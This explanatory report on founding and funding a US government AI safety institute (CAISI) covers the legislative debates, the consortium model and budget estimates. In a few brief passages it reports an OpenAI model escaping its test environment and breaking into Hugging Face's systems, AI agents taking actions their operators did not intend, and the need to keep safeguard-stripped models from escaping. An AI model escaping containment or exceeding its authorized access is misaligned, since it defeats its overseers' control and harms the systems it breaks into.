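# Statutory Funding or a Voluntary Consortium: How to Found, Pay for and Empower a Government AI Safety Institute

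## What a government AI safety institute does, and two ways to found one

A government AI safety institute is a public body whose technical staff test advanced AI models and study how to test them well. The United Kingdom and the United States each announced one in November 2023, and other governments followed. The US institute is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. CAISI has had three names in three years. Congress funds it but has never passed a law creating it. CAISI cannot order an AI company to do anything.

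The institutes also work together through an international network, which the US institute founded in November 2024. According to NIST's *International Consensus and Open Questions on Best Practices for Automated AI Evaluations*, government bodies from nine countries, including Kenya and Singapore, and from the European Union now belong to the network.

### What the institute does

Testing is a safety institute's best-known task. CAISI's staff concentrate on demonstrable dangers, chiefly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and look for backdoors in rival countries' systems, according to the institute's official NIST page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

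To test a model before its release, an institute needs early access from the developer. On May 5, 2026, CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that allow for this. Developers may also supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. A public chatbot will usually refuse to help with a nerve agent, so a tester learns something about the safeguard but little about what the model could do without it. Anthropic and OpenAI had made similar agreements in August 2024. CAISI has since renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*.

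A government institute can test a model after release without anyone's consent. On June 16, 2026, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 as an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, and CAISI then assessed it. CAISI had assessed another Chinese open-weight model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, in April. It can examine such models as closely as it likes, but for a closed American model it needs an agreement with the developer or must use the public version with its safeguards in place, as any customer would.

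Measurement research is less visible. In *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, a post on CAISI's research blog, Keller, Steed and Bergman complain that many evaluations are reported without a precise statement of what they measured. A developer may claim that a model is good at mathematical reasoning when the test measured how often it answered a set of math problems correctly. Whether that score is a fair measure of mathematical reasoning is a question of construct validity, and the post lists many such questions that remain open. One is how well tests before deployment predict risk afterwards, and much of the value of pre-release testing depends on the answer.

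NIST has made progress on the narrower problem of how to interpret a test score. It distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", the share of a fixed set of questions a model answers correctly, from "generalized accuracy", the share it would get right across the wider population of similar questions, according to the trade news site ExecutiveGov. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. If those questions are a random draw from that population, the usual standard error is the square root of 0.8 × 0.2 / 100, or four percentage points, so the model's generalized accuracy could plausibly lie anywhere between about 72 and 88 percent. A rival's score of 84 on the same test would then be weak evidence that the rival is better. NIST suggests using statistical models called generalized linear mixed models, which can estimate the difficulty of the questions together with the ability of the AI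 systems. These give a more precise account of the uncertainty if the analyst specifies them correctly.

The institute's third task is to turn such findings into guidance. In January 2026 it released a draft of NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which deals with language models, and gave the public 60 days to comment. The draft covers choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analyzing and reporting the results. It is mainly for technical staff at companies that build, deploy or evaluate AI, and it presents the practices as voluntary. A second draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, followed on November 24, 2026, and is open for comment until February 22, 2027. "Uplift" is how much more a person can do with a model's help, for instance in a biology laboratory, and "SI" is the administration's new abbreviation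 for AI.

CAISI also advises the rest of the government. NIST announced that CAISI has a memorandum of understanding with the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much federal purchasing, to help evaluate AI models when agencies buy them. CAISI's official duties include similar work with the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and with the intelligence agencies.

### Three names and no law

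The executive branch created the institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, on its own authority. The Commerce Department set it up within NIST at President Biden's direction, partly to carry out tasks that his executive order on AI had given the department, according to an early department press release, *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*. The institute's first senior staff included Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher whose job was to design and run tests for capabilities that bear on national security. In early 2024 the department added a consortium of outside organizations. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, but the institute continued to operate.

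Trump's Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced in June 2025 that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Slides from NIST (2025) confirm that it remained part of NIST. Officials said dropping "safety" from the name reflected a shift toward innovation and standards, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news outlet. A few days before the announcement, Lutnick had said the center would give companies somewhere to have a model checked, "and we're not going to regulate it", according to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

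In September 2026 Trump ordered the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", as Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026) describes. CAISI therefore took its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. By the end of that month the agency's general page on AI, first published in 2017, had become NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), though it still listed older documents, such as the AI Risk Management Framework, under their old names. The center's own page at NIST uses the new name but still lists a "CAISI Assessment" of GLM-5.2 among its news.

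Congress did not have to vote on any of these changes, on the changes of director during 2026, or on the halt to the center's published research. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported the halt in November.

On June 25, 2026, the House science committee voted unanimously for a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would write the center into law. The bill would also rename the center again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The full House, the Senate and the president must also act before the bill becomes law, and as of early December 2026 the center still had no authorizing statute.

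### The vocabulary of bills and standards

In the US, creating a program and paying for it usually take two laws. An *authorization* creates the program or states how much Congress may provide for it. An *appropriation*, usually annual, lets an agency spend money. If Congress authorizes $20 million a year for a center, the appropriations committees may recommend that sum, half of it, or nothing. They also often provide money for work that no authorization mentions.

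A *consortium* is a group of companies, universities and other bodies that join an agency's work by agreement and may leave it. NIST's current consortium has six task groups on different parts of AI measurement and evaluation.

A *consensus standard* is a technical specification agreed on by the participants in an open standards body, such as the International Organization for Standardization. It binds a company only if a law, contract or regulator requires compliance. CAISI's guidance drafts are not consensus standards, because NIST writes them itself and decides what to do with the comments. But the institute also helps industry develop voluntary standards, and some in the administration want that to be its main work. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told a House panel that standards are "the focus that they should have", MeriTalk reported.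 An institute focused on standards could be very useful to industry without gaining any power over it.

### Two models, and the mixture in between

Congress can found an institute by statute, through an act that names it, places it in a department and lists its duties. The act can also authorize a budget for several years and give the institute powers over companies. A president who dislikes the institute can still neglect it, but only another act can remove it from the law.

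The alternative is a voluntary consortium, which government convenes and in which industry does much of the work. An agency announces a subject and invites outsiders to join. Those who sign an agreement supply people, models to examine, and drafts of documents, which the agency edits and publishes. A consortium can be set up quickly. The US institute had one within months of its own founding, without new legislation. But a consortium lasts only as long as both the agency and the members want it to.

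CAISI already combines these two designs, though people often present them as rivals, and a bill's sponsor still has to decide how much to put in the text. Congress founded its parent agency, now called NIST, by statute in 1901, and public money pays for the center. Companies supply the unreleased models and some of the tests by agreement. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), Scale AI published DualChem in October 2026, the first benchmark from its partnership with the institute. The test is meant to help government agencies judge the risk of AI models in chemistry.

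The nonprofit OpenMined provides software under a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), a contract under which a federal laboratory and an outside party share work. The software is used to analyze data that stays with its owner. This suits a developer who will allow a model to be evaluated but won't hand over trade secrets, and NIST cites protecting intellectual property as one reason for the project.

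Which parts of a proposed institute Congress should fix in law, and which it can leave to agreement, depends on what the law is supposed to achieve.

### Who pays, what the legal footing is, and what the institute can compel

A "stronger" AI safety institute might be better funded, more permanent, or able to make companies obey it. These are separate goals, and achieving one does little to achieve the other two.

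Congress can fund an AI safety institute without first establishing it by statute. For fiscal 2026 it appropriated up to $10 million for CAISI, according to Roll Call, although no act had established the center. The money reached CAISI through NIST.

Obernolte's bill would do the reverse. It would authorize $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 through 2032, double the current ceiling. The center would have a secure legal existence but no additional money until Congress passed an appropriation.

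A statutory basis does not guarantee an institute power over companies either. At the same session, the committee approved a bill that would require NIST to set up a voluntary program for tracking vulnerabilities and flaws in AI systems. The bill would bind NIST, but developers could decline to take part without breaking the law. Because Congress can write the voluntary model into statute, a reader who sees "shall" in a bill about AI testing should check whom it binds.

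Compulsion can also come from outside the institute. The GSA could make a satisfactory CAISI evaluation a condition of its contracts with AI vendors. Vendors that wanted federal business would then have a contractual duty to meet that condition, even though CAISI's budget and legal status had not changed. However, a company that did not want to sell to the government could ignore it.

The federal car-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, has all three: a statute, an annual appropriation and the power to prescribe standards that carmakers must meet. Its staff run crash tests much as CAISI's staff run model tests, which is why ABC News compares the two. But the regulator can order a recall when a car fails to meet a federal safety standard, whereas CAISI can only report what it found.

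## Whether Congress should write the institute into law: the arguments on both sides

Congress has been debating whether to write the institute into law since 2024. In July 2024, the Senate Commerce Committee approved the Future of AI Innovation Act, sponsored by Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, and Todd Young, an Indiana Republican. The bill would have given the institute a legal basis and the job of developing voluntary standards. Lawmakers hoped to attach it to the annual defense policy bill, but it was left out amid objections from a few Senate Republicans, according to Axios' *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill*. Cantwell and Young reintroduced it in February 2026, four months before the House science committee approved Obernolte's bill.

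The institute already exists, so much of the disagreement is about what a law would add to it and what else the law would bring.

### Money for work that helps every developer

When one developer pays for a better way to measure whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, its rivals can use the method too. If the method prevents an accident, it protects the whole industry's reputation. Economists call such a method a public good because one firm's use leaves no less for the others and it is hard to exclude anyone. Each firm therefore has a reason to let the others pay, so the work gets less money than the firms themselves would like. On this argument, the government should fund it.

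Suppose five developers each decide whether to put $1 million a year into shared test methods. Each $1 million prevents $3 million in expected losses, spread evenly among the five, so every developer gains $600,000 whether or not it paid.

| Developers that pay | Net gain to each that pays | Net gain to each that does not |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −$0.4 million | $0.6 million |
| 4 | $1.4 million | $2.4 million |
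| 5 | $2.0 million | (none left) |

Each of the five developers is $2 million better off if everyone pays than if no one does. But any one of them can raise its gain to $2.4 million by dropping out while the others pay. All five have this incentive, and if they all drop out, nobody gains. This problem arises whenever a dollar of spending returns less than a dollar to the spender (here 60 cents) but more than a dollar to the group (here $3). The general public gains as well, but the developers have little reason to count that benefit, so they might spend too little even under a binding pact.

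Alexandra Reeve Givens, who heads the nonprofit Center for Democracy and Technology, came close to making this argument when the institute's staff faced layoffs in early 2025. She said the institute coordinated "the kind of work that needs to happen for the entire industry to succeed", according to Meyer's *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration's reported targeting of standards agency* (2025). In April 2024, more than 80 organizations, companies and universities sent appropriators a letter asking them to fund NIST's request for AI work in full, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2024), which helped send it.

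The argument is sound but applies less widely than it seems to. A developer gains a good deal from testing its own model and will pay to do so whatever its rivals do. In the example, a firm that expected to keep $1.2 million of the $3 million would pay alone. So there is a good case for spending public money on shared methods and research on threats, but a much weaker one for spending it on routine tests of a single product.

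The free-rider problem is also an argument for an appropriation, which the institute already gets without a statute. A law becomes necessary if developers have to pay, because a voluntary fund would face the same problem. The Great American AI Act, a draft by Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would let CAISI charge large frontier developers fees on top of its public money, according to Trahan's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*.

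### Continuity, recruitment and partners

Obernolte's main argument is continuity. At a House hearing in January 2026, he told Kratsios, the White House science adviser, that the Biden and Trump administrations had each set up a body with many of the same functions. He called it "unhealthy" for every administration to start a new agency for a long-term mission, according to Lima-Strong's *Transcript* (2026). The reasoning is that skilled people will not join, and managers cannot plan research over several years, unless they expect the institute to outlast the next election. A statute can provide that assurance, unlike an executive order. Obernolte's bill would require the Secretary of Commerce to establish the center within 60 days of enactment, according to the text the House Science Committee (2026) published before its vote.

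The institute's own history gives this argument mixed support. In the summer of 2024 its survival looked doubtful, MeriTalk reported, because the Republican platform promised to repeal the Biden order behind it. Trump repealed the order, but the institute survived. The more serious threat came a month later, when news outlets reported that the administration was about to fire as many as 500 NIST employees who were still on probation. Probation usually lasts a year, and Meyer pointed out that most of the institute's staff were still on it. A law naming the institute would have required the department to keep it, but would not have stopped the department from firing most of its staff.

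Recruitment depends more on pay than on permanence. Kratsios told a House hearing in July 2026 that the experts CAISI needs could easily earn more in the private sector, and that he wanted an organization able to bring them in for "tours of duty", according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. People who plan to stay only a couple of years gain little from a guarantee that the institute will last for decades. A law can still help by making exceptions to federal personnel rules, and for recruitment those exceptions may matter more than the clause that establishes the center. The Great American AI Act draft would let the center pay "critical technical experts" more than the ordinary federal scale allows. Obernolte's narrower bill limits how many such experts the center may hire. He offered an amendment to remove the limit, then withdrew it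 because nobody yet knew the right number, Roll Call reported.

Companies have their own continuity argument. Before handing over an unreleased model, a developer must check that the testers' security is adequate, agree on terms and explain its safeguards, and it has to repeat much of this if the government changes its testers. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, complained in July 2026 that the government was testing models before it had finished its framework for testing them. He wrote in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (2026) that companies needed "a consistent and repeatable approach" and that CAISI could supply "durable federal capacity".

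Making the center permanent would not guarantee that it behaves consistently, though. In June 2026, administration officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations (Center for AI Safety, *AISN #75*). A clause that only establishes the center would not prevent such an instruction, so Congress would also need to pass separate provisions on independence.

Supporters' last argument is that a foreign agency will share confidential methods only with an institute it expects to last. In October 2024, more than 60 companies, nonprofits and universities asked Congress to authorize the institute before the end of the year, pointing out that other countries were founding their own (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Tech Industry and Safety Groups Push for AI Safety Institute*). The Young-Cantwell bill would form a coalition with US allies on AI standards (Sen. Todd Young, *Young,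 Cantwell Reintroduce Future of AI Innovation Act*, 2026).

This is the weakest argument for a statute. The US founded the international network of institutes without one. In the endorsements in Sen. Todd Young's *Future of AI Innovation* (2026), the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), a trade group, backs the bill partly because Britain's institute has ten times the staff and funding, but that compares resources, not legal status. Allies also watch American foreign policy. Kratsios told the January hearing that the administration was pushing back against "global AI governance" at the United Nations and the G7, and a clause about a coalition would not change that policy.

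### Will a fixed mandate go out of date?

Congress may take years to amend a law, while AI systems change within months, so a list of duties written today could soon have the institute's staff working on the wrong problems. Senator Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, called for "incremental and targeted" AI laws in his July 2024 opening statement, which the committee published as *Congress Should Not Allow a Big Govt-Big Tech Takeover of AI*. Supporters of codification also worry about rigid duties. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for federal law, asks that CAISI remain free to take on new responsibilities as risks emerge.

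The June 2026 committee session suggests how quickly a statutory list of duties can become outdated. Members were still adding duties on the day of the vote, including two that a 2024 statute might well have left out. According to the House Science Committee's record of amendments, Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, added standards for AI agents, and George Whitesides, a California Democrat, added the assessment of trends in AI research that AI systems carry out on their own.

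One way to keep the mandate from going out of date is to write the duties broadly. NIST has worked under a founding statute since 1901, and Congress did not have to foresee AI for NIST to house CAISI. The other way is to set an expiry date. Roll Call reported that the draft Great American AI Act would end CAISI's authorities three years after enactment. That would force Congress to review the mandate, but it would also remove most of the continuity that a statute is supposed to provide. A manager hiring at the end of the second year could promise a recruit only twelve months of work. Broad permanent duties, with spending levels that Congress has to renew, would keep the mandate current and disrupt planning less.

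### Will a testing body become a regulator?

Cruz's main objection in 2024 was that codifying the institute would lead to regulation. According to MeriTalk, he said the Senate bill would write into law "a radical AI Safety Institute" controlled by White House appointees and people from the big technology companies. He argued that AI companies exaggerate the dangers of their products, place former employees in government, and then applaud the new bureaucracy, which protects them from smaller competitors. His argument depends on two premises, that permanent agencies accumulate duties and that regulators adopt "voluntary" tests as the measure of compliance. If both are true, voting for an advisory institute would eventually produce a regulator.

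Later proposals partly support his view. Obernolte himself describes CAISI's evaluations as part of a "regulatory toolbox" for agencies that oversee particular industries. Under the draft Great American AI Act, CAISI would license the private auditors who check large developers, and would set up the system through which developers report serious incidents within 15 days. OpenAI wants CAISI's evaluations to become mandatory for the most capable models once the center is ready.

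But each of these steps needs another act of Congress, which members can vote against. The government has also intervened in the companies' business without a statute for the institute. In June 2026, when CAISI had no authorizing law, the administration ordered Anthropic to restrict access to its Fable model, the first order of its kind, according to the Center for AI Safety. A legislator who fears an overbearing institute might prefer a statute that limits its powers.

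Cruz's claim about protecting incumbents does not fit the current drafts well. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* explains that the Great American AI Act's obligations would fall on developers with more than $500 million in revenue. Small competitors would be exempt, at least until they grew.

His own position has also shifted. In 2024 he called the existential dangers of AI "all theoretical". Semafor reported that by September 2026 he was working with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, and John Thune, the Senate majority leader, on legislation against catastrophic biological and nuclear risks. That legislation may still count as "targeted", but by working on it he concedes that some of the dangers deserve a law.

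### Duplication, and who should write the standards

Developers test their own models before release, and some hire outside evaluators, so taxpayers would be paying for the same tests a second time. Cruz made the broader point sarcastically, saying that private individuals had built AI "without the government's help" and that the industry could now supposedly succeed only with it.

Government tests of ordinary capabilities do overlap with companies' own tests. But the government has classified intelligence and expertise in chemical, biological and nuclear defense that no private company can replicate, as OpenAI acknowledges. A second test is also useful when the company selling the product ran the first, much as an outside audit makes a company's accounts more credible.

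Private evaluators could take on some of this work, but supporters of a strong institute disagree on how much. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* would let government-approved private firms gradually take over testing, as long as the government keeps the authority to act when they fail. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique of OpenAI's blueprint, suggests that because there are only about five frontier laboratories, government testers could be faster and more independent than a new market of private ones. Both approaches leave work for a public institute, so the duplication argument is mostly a reason for it to avoid tests that others already do well.

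A related objection is that the people who build and use AI systems should draft the standards, because they know which requirements are practical and are more likely to follow rules they helped to write. OpenAI seems ready to act on this. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026), Lehane writes that the company will work with other laboratories on voluntary standards "with or without government support", although he adds that these would complement federal safeguards, not replace them.

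The Senate bill already gives industry a large role, since the center would develop voluntary guidelines with companies and federal agencies. The remaining question is who runs the process. The objection is also hard to reconcile with Cruz's complaint about capture. If it is a problem that former AI company employees help write the rules, letting the companies write them alone makes it worse.

Kratsios, who wants CAISI to concentrate on standards, takes a middle position. When Obernolte asked him in January whether Congress should codify the center, he praised its standards work but did not say yes. In July he told Obernolte that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources".

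### What else comes with the bill

A bill that looks likely to pass attracts amendments that serve other causes. In 2024 the Senate committee amended the institute's bill to include a provision from Cruz on race and sex. According to Transformer, the amendment would have required the White House to bar federal agencies from issuing guidance saying, for example, that AI systems should be "designed in an equitable way". Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a professor of data science at Brown University, said the amendment destroyed the bill. IT Brew (2024) reported that, according to a committee spokesperson, Cantwell accepted it to avoid delay and believed there would be "many opportunities to fix the legislation". The bill later stalled.

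The draft Great American AI Act would both write CAISI into law and preempt, or override, many state AI laws for three years, according to Kelley's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). Critics fear that because the institute is popular, its supporters may feel obliged to accept the loss of state protections to get it into law. Zoe Lofgren of California, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, said in January 2026 that Congress should not stop states from protecting their citizens while passing nothing itself. Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, called preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner. Kratsios defends preemption, arguing that fifty different sets of rules favor the biggest companies, which can best afford to comply.

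A state law can lose its force on the day the president signs the bill, while test methods and licensed auditors take years to develop. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that the state rules may be gone before the federal ones work. If the center needed 18 months to hire staff and license its first auditors, half of the draft's three-year preemption would already have passed. A drafter can avoid this gap by delaying preemption until the federal system is running.

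Alternatively, a drafter can leave preemption out. Obernolte's stand-alone bill does not depend on it, and the House committee approved that bill unanimously. Rep. Zoe Lofgren called the bill "critical legislation" in *Ranking Member Lofgren's Opening Statement at Full Committee Markup* (2026). But the bill may be too modest to get time on the House floor, whereas a package that also settles the dispute over state laws has more people pushing for it.

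### Why companies support codification, and how far

OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft all endorsed the 2024 Senate bill in the week of the committee's vote, Transformer reported. The bill offered them voluntary standards from an agency with no regulatory power, which might reassure business customers who were nervous about AI. Public money for testing also appeals to companies, for the reasons in the free-rider example, and a federal test gives them legitimacy. Technology lobbyists have pressed for a government testing protocol that would certify AI firms while leaving them to operate as they see fit, according to Government Technology. A company could support the bill for any of these reasons without wanting an institute that can give it orders.

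OpenAI supports government testing of AI models but opposes making developers get approval before a release. In June 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, went to Washington to argue for this position and ask Congress for more money for testing at the Commerce Department, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's Altman to urge US lawmakers not to require AI model approvals* (2026). The company's blueprint, published the same week, would establish CAISI permanently and later require the most capable models to go through its evaluation. The center could recommend changes but could not block a release. If it missed a legal deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

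Because of that last provision, the requirement would bind developers only as far as CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up with them, as the Institute for Security and Technology observes. Congress could pass the mandate but underfund the center, which would leave something close to the present voluntary system. OpenAI's request for more funding counts in its favor, because the obligation it proposes would depend on that money.

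By September OpenAI was calling for mandatory national safety requirements, and it endorsed four California bills, including some it had earlier declined to support. Sceptics were unimpressed, since every item on the company's list was something a well-resourced laboratory already does, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*. Even so, a legal duty would stop a company from dropping such a practice when it became expensive. However, OpenAI did not ask for the government to have the power to overrule its decision to release a model.

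Anthropic (2026) goes further. Its June framework accepts fines that grow with a company's global revenue, and sets out ways an agency could stop a developer from deploying more models until it corrected its violations, or in extreme cases require limits on models already in use. Anthropic presents these as options for policymakers, not a single recommendation, and would limit the agency's use of them. For instance, the agency might have to go to court, or might be able to act only on a fixed list of violations and not on its own view of the risk. Anthropic would accept preemption of state laws only if the federal rules were at least as strong as the strongest in its framework, whereas OpenAI includes preemption in its proposal.

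The two companies agree on strengthening the government's testers but disagree about whether anyone should be able to stop a release. Outside the industry, support for stricter rules grew over the summer of 2026, after an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In Public Citizen's *An Open Letter to Members of the United States Congress* (2026), civil-society groups then complained that developers were building powerful systems without "legally binding standards". Cantwell, whose bill was about voluntary standards, released a separate framework for catastrophic risks in October, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

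Groups that endorsed the voluntary bills might not support them if a sponsor added compulsory clauses. SIIA, for example, praised the Young-Cantwell bill for its guidance, benchmarks and partnerships, but its members might object to fines.

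## Estimating what the work costs

Proposals for CAISI's annual budget range from the $10 million it gets now to $100 million. Obernolte's bill would authorize $20 million, the most that a House budget ceiling allowed. But in July he told Kratsios that the center's real needs would be "closer to $100 million a year", FedScoop reported. He had proposed that sum in a June amendment, which he withdrew, saying the exact need was still unknown. Pricing each task separately gives at least a rough estimate.

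### Pricing the tasks

The most detailed public cost breakdown is in NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*, which requests $16.05 million to expand CAISI. The money would create 34 posts. NIST expects to fill them gradually, so it budgets for the equivalent of 25 people working full-time in the first year. Most of the scientists would earn $143,913 or $169,279, depending on grade.

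Pay and benefits come to $5.1 million, less than a third of the total, so a drafter who budgets only for them will ask for far too little. Contracts and other outside services cost $5.7 million. Equipment, its upkeep, communications and utilities cost another $4.1 million, and grants, supplies and travel make up the rest.

Suppose a new institute must carry out 12 full assessments of AI models a year. If each assessment takes 60 person-weeks and a tester works 45 weeks a year, the institute needs 16 testers (12 × 60 / 45). It might also need 12 people to write and validate new tests, eight for measurement research and guidance, eight engineers to run and protect the computers, and six people for management and work with other agencies, for a total of 50 staff. These staffing numbers are assumptions, which a designer should replace with better ones where possible.

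| Item | Basis | $ million a year |
|---|---|---|
| Pay and benefits | NIST's average salary of about $145,500, plus 37% for benefits | 10.0 |
| Research contracts and grants | NIST's rate, about $152,000 per staff-year | 7.6 |
| Other services, travel, supplies | NIST's rate, about $124,000 per staff-year | 6.2 |
| Computing | Assumption: 200 AI chips rented all year at $3 an hour each | 5.3 |
| Secure rooms and networks | Assumption: $10 million to build, spread over ten years, plus $1 million a year to run | 2.0 |
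| Total | | 31.1 |

The last two items, which total $7.3 million, are assumptions because NIST does not price computing or secure rooms separately. For a staff of 50, NIST's spending on equipment, upkeep, communications and utilities would be $8.2 million, so the assumptions are at least roughly the right size. Spreading the construction cost over ten years makes the total look smaller. The builders would have to be paid at the start, which would raise the first year's budget to about $40 million.

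Saving money on the secure rooms would be risky. An institute that holds unreleased models, some with their safeguards removed, has to prevent them from being stolen or escaping. Over the summer of 2026, several organizations reported that AI agents had taken consequential actions their operators did not intend. The UK's AI Security Institute was one of them, according to the country's AI minister's statement to Parliament (Narayan, *Artificial intelligence update*, 2026).

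Biology experiments are the other expense that can grow very large. The UK is putting £100 million, or about $134 million, into a new laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). That laboratory's purpose is different from testing models, but its price suggests that a 50-person institute should pay an existing laboratory to run its experiments rather than build its own. Consortium members may also contribute computing or staff time, which would reduce the institute's costs.

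The cost of a useful test will probably rise. Narayan said the UK institute had found that the length of the cyber tasks AI models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, and that the newest models were well ahead of that trend. At that rate, the length grows more than fivefold in a year. Longer tasks take experts more time to write and use more computing to run. Cheaper computing will offset some of the increase, but a budget fixed for six years, as in Obernolte's bill, could buy fewer useful tests each year.

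### What $10 million, $20 million and $100 million would buy

The whole of NIST's requested increase works out at about $640,000 per staff-year, which gives a quick way to convert a budget into people.

| Annual budget | Staff | What it might cover |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 16 | About four published assessments a year, with little room for research |
| $20 million | 31 | About six assessments and a small research program |
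| $100 million | 156 | Several testing teams working at once, the institute's own computing, and large experiments with human participants |

The first two estimates of output draw on NIST's forecasts. On its existing base of $11 million, CAISI would publish four testing reports in 2027. With the increase to $27 million, it would publish eight that year, rising to 12 by 2029. The extra reports would work out at about $4 million each in 2027 and about $2.3 million by 2029, though the money also pays for research and for work that never becomes a report.

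No comparable forecast exists for $100 million. That sum would pay for the 50-person institute above three times over, which makes sense if the government wants to test every major release from every large developer, often at short notice. CAISI now has a handful of agreements, and no one is required to submit a model, so it probably couldn't use that much on testing alone.

It would also struggle to spend the money quickly. In fiscal 2025, NIST's whole AI program, which includes CAISI, committed only $38 million of the $51 million Congress had appropriated and filled the equivalent of 67 of its 81 posts. That was the year of the threatened layoffs, so it may not be typical. Even so, an institute whose budget rose tenfold in one year would probably leave much of the money unspent or pass it to contractors. Raising the budget in steps over three or four years would waste less.

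### What CAISI had in 2026

CAISI's appropriation for fiscal 2026 was up to $10 million, the same as in each of the two years before. But Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts CAISI's resources for the year at about $15 million. The difference is half of a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances federal agencies' technology projects. Transformer divides the loan over two years.

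The division is approximate. The Technology Modernization Fund's *Improving AI evaluations for a smarter future* dates the loan to July 2024 and reports that NIST has committed $6.2 million of it. The page also gives a "repayment status" of 20 percent without defining the term. The entry for a newer project in the fund's *Our investments* reads "not yet initiated", so the percentage probably shows how much an agency has repaid. If NIST must repay the full $10 million, it has repaid $2 million and still owes $8 million.

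A loan lets an institute spend earlier but does not increase the total it can spend. If CAISI had to repay $8 million over four years out of a flat annual appropriation of $10 million, it would have $8 million a year left for its work. It could use the loan for one-time costs, such as software or a set of tests. Using it to hire permanent staff would be a mistake, because their salaries would continue after the loan ran out.

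Haley Stevens, a Michigan Democrat, made a similar point when the money was announced. She called it a "one-time grant" and said that investing in AI safety required "consistent and sufficient appropriations", according to FedScoop's *New TMF investments support AI Safety Institute, upgrades to nuclear emergency response*. If NIST does have to repay the money, it is closer to a loan than a grant.

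### The UK institute: more money, still no statute

American supporters of a bigger budget for CAISI usually point to the UK AI Security Institute, but estimates of the funding gap differ. Transformer says the UK institute has "almost six times" CAISI's funding, while ABC News puts it at about eight times. SIIA put the ratio at ten to one in the endorsements that Sen. Todd Young published.

Most of the disagreement is about the American figure. Transformer counts half the loan and divides by $15 million, which implies a UK budget of just under $90 million. ABC News divides by the $10 million appropriation, which implies about $80 million. SIIA gives no amounts, but ten times the appropriation would be $100 million. A UK budget of £66 million, for instance, would fit all three fairly well. At the exchange rate in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, that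 is about $89 million, which is 5.9 times $15 million and 8.9 times $10 million. The remaining differences could come from rounding and exchange rates.

The appropriation is the right figure to divide by when comparing what each legislature provides, but the loan should be added to it when comparing what each institute could spend in 2026. Either ratio may soon be out of date, because the UK government announced an additional £120 million for its institute in October 2026. HM Treasury did not say what period the money covers. Spread over four years, it would add £30 million a year.

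The staff ratios are harder to reconcile. Transformer reports that the UK institute has more than three times CAISI's staff, while SIIA claims ten times, and neither gives a headcount. If Transformer is right about both staff and money, the UK institute spends up to twice as much per employee as CAISI. Some of that money goes to outside researchers, since the AI Security Institute lists more than £15 million in research grants among its work. Companies also contribute. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* reports that OpenAI pledged £5.6 million to the institute's Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems act as intended.

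The UK institute has all this without a statute of its own. At the end of November 2026, its web page for de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) still described it as a research organization within a government department. It also cannot compel developers to hand over their models. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists the lack of statutory powers for model access among ten gaps in the UK's arrangements.

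The UK institute has nonetheless produced a good deal. Developers often release a model with a system card, which reports the results of its safety tests. Transformer reported that the cards for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by the UK institute and none found by CAISI, though CAISI may have passed on findings privately.

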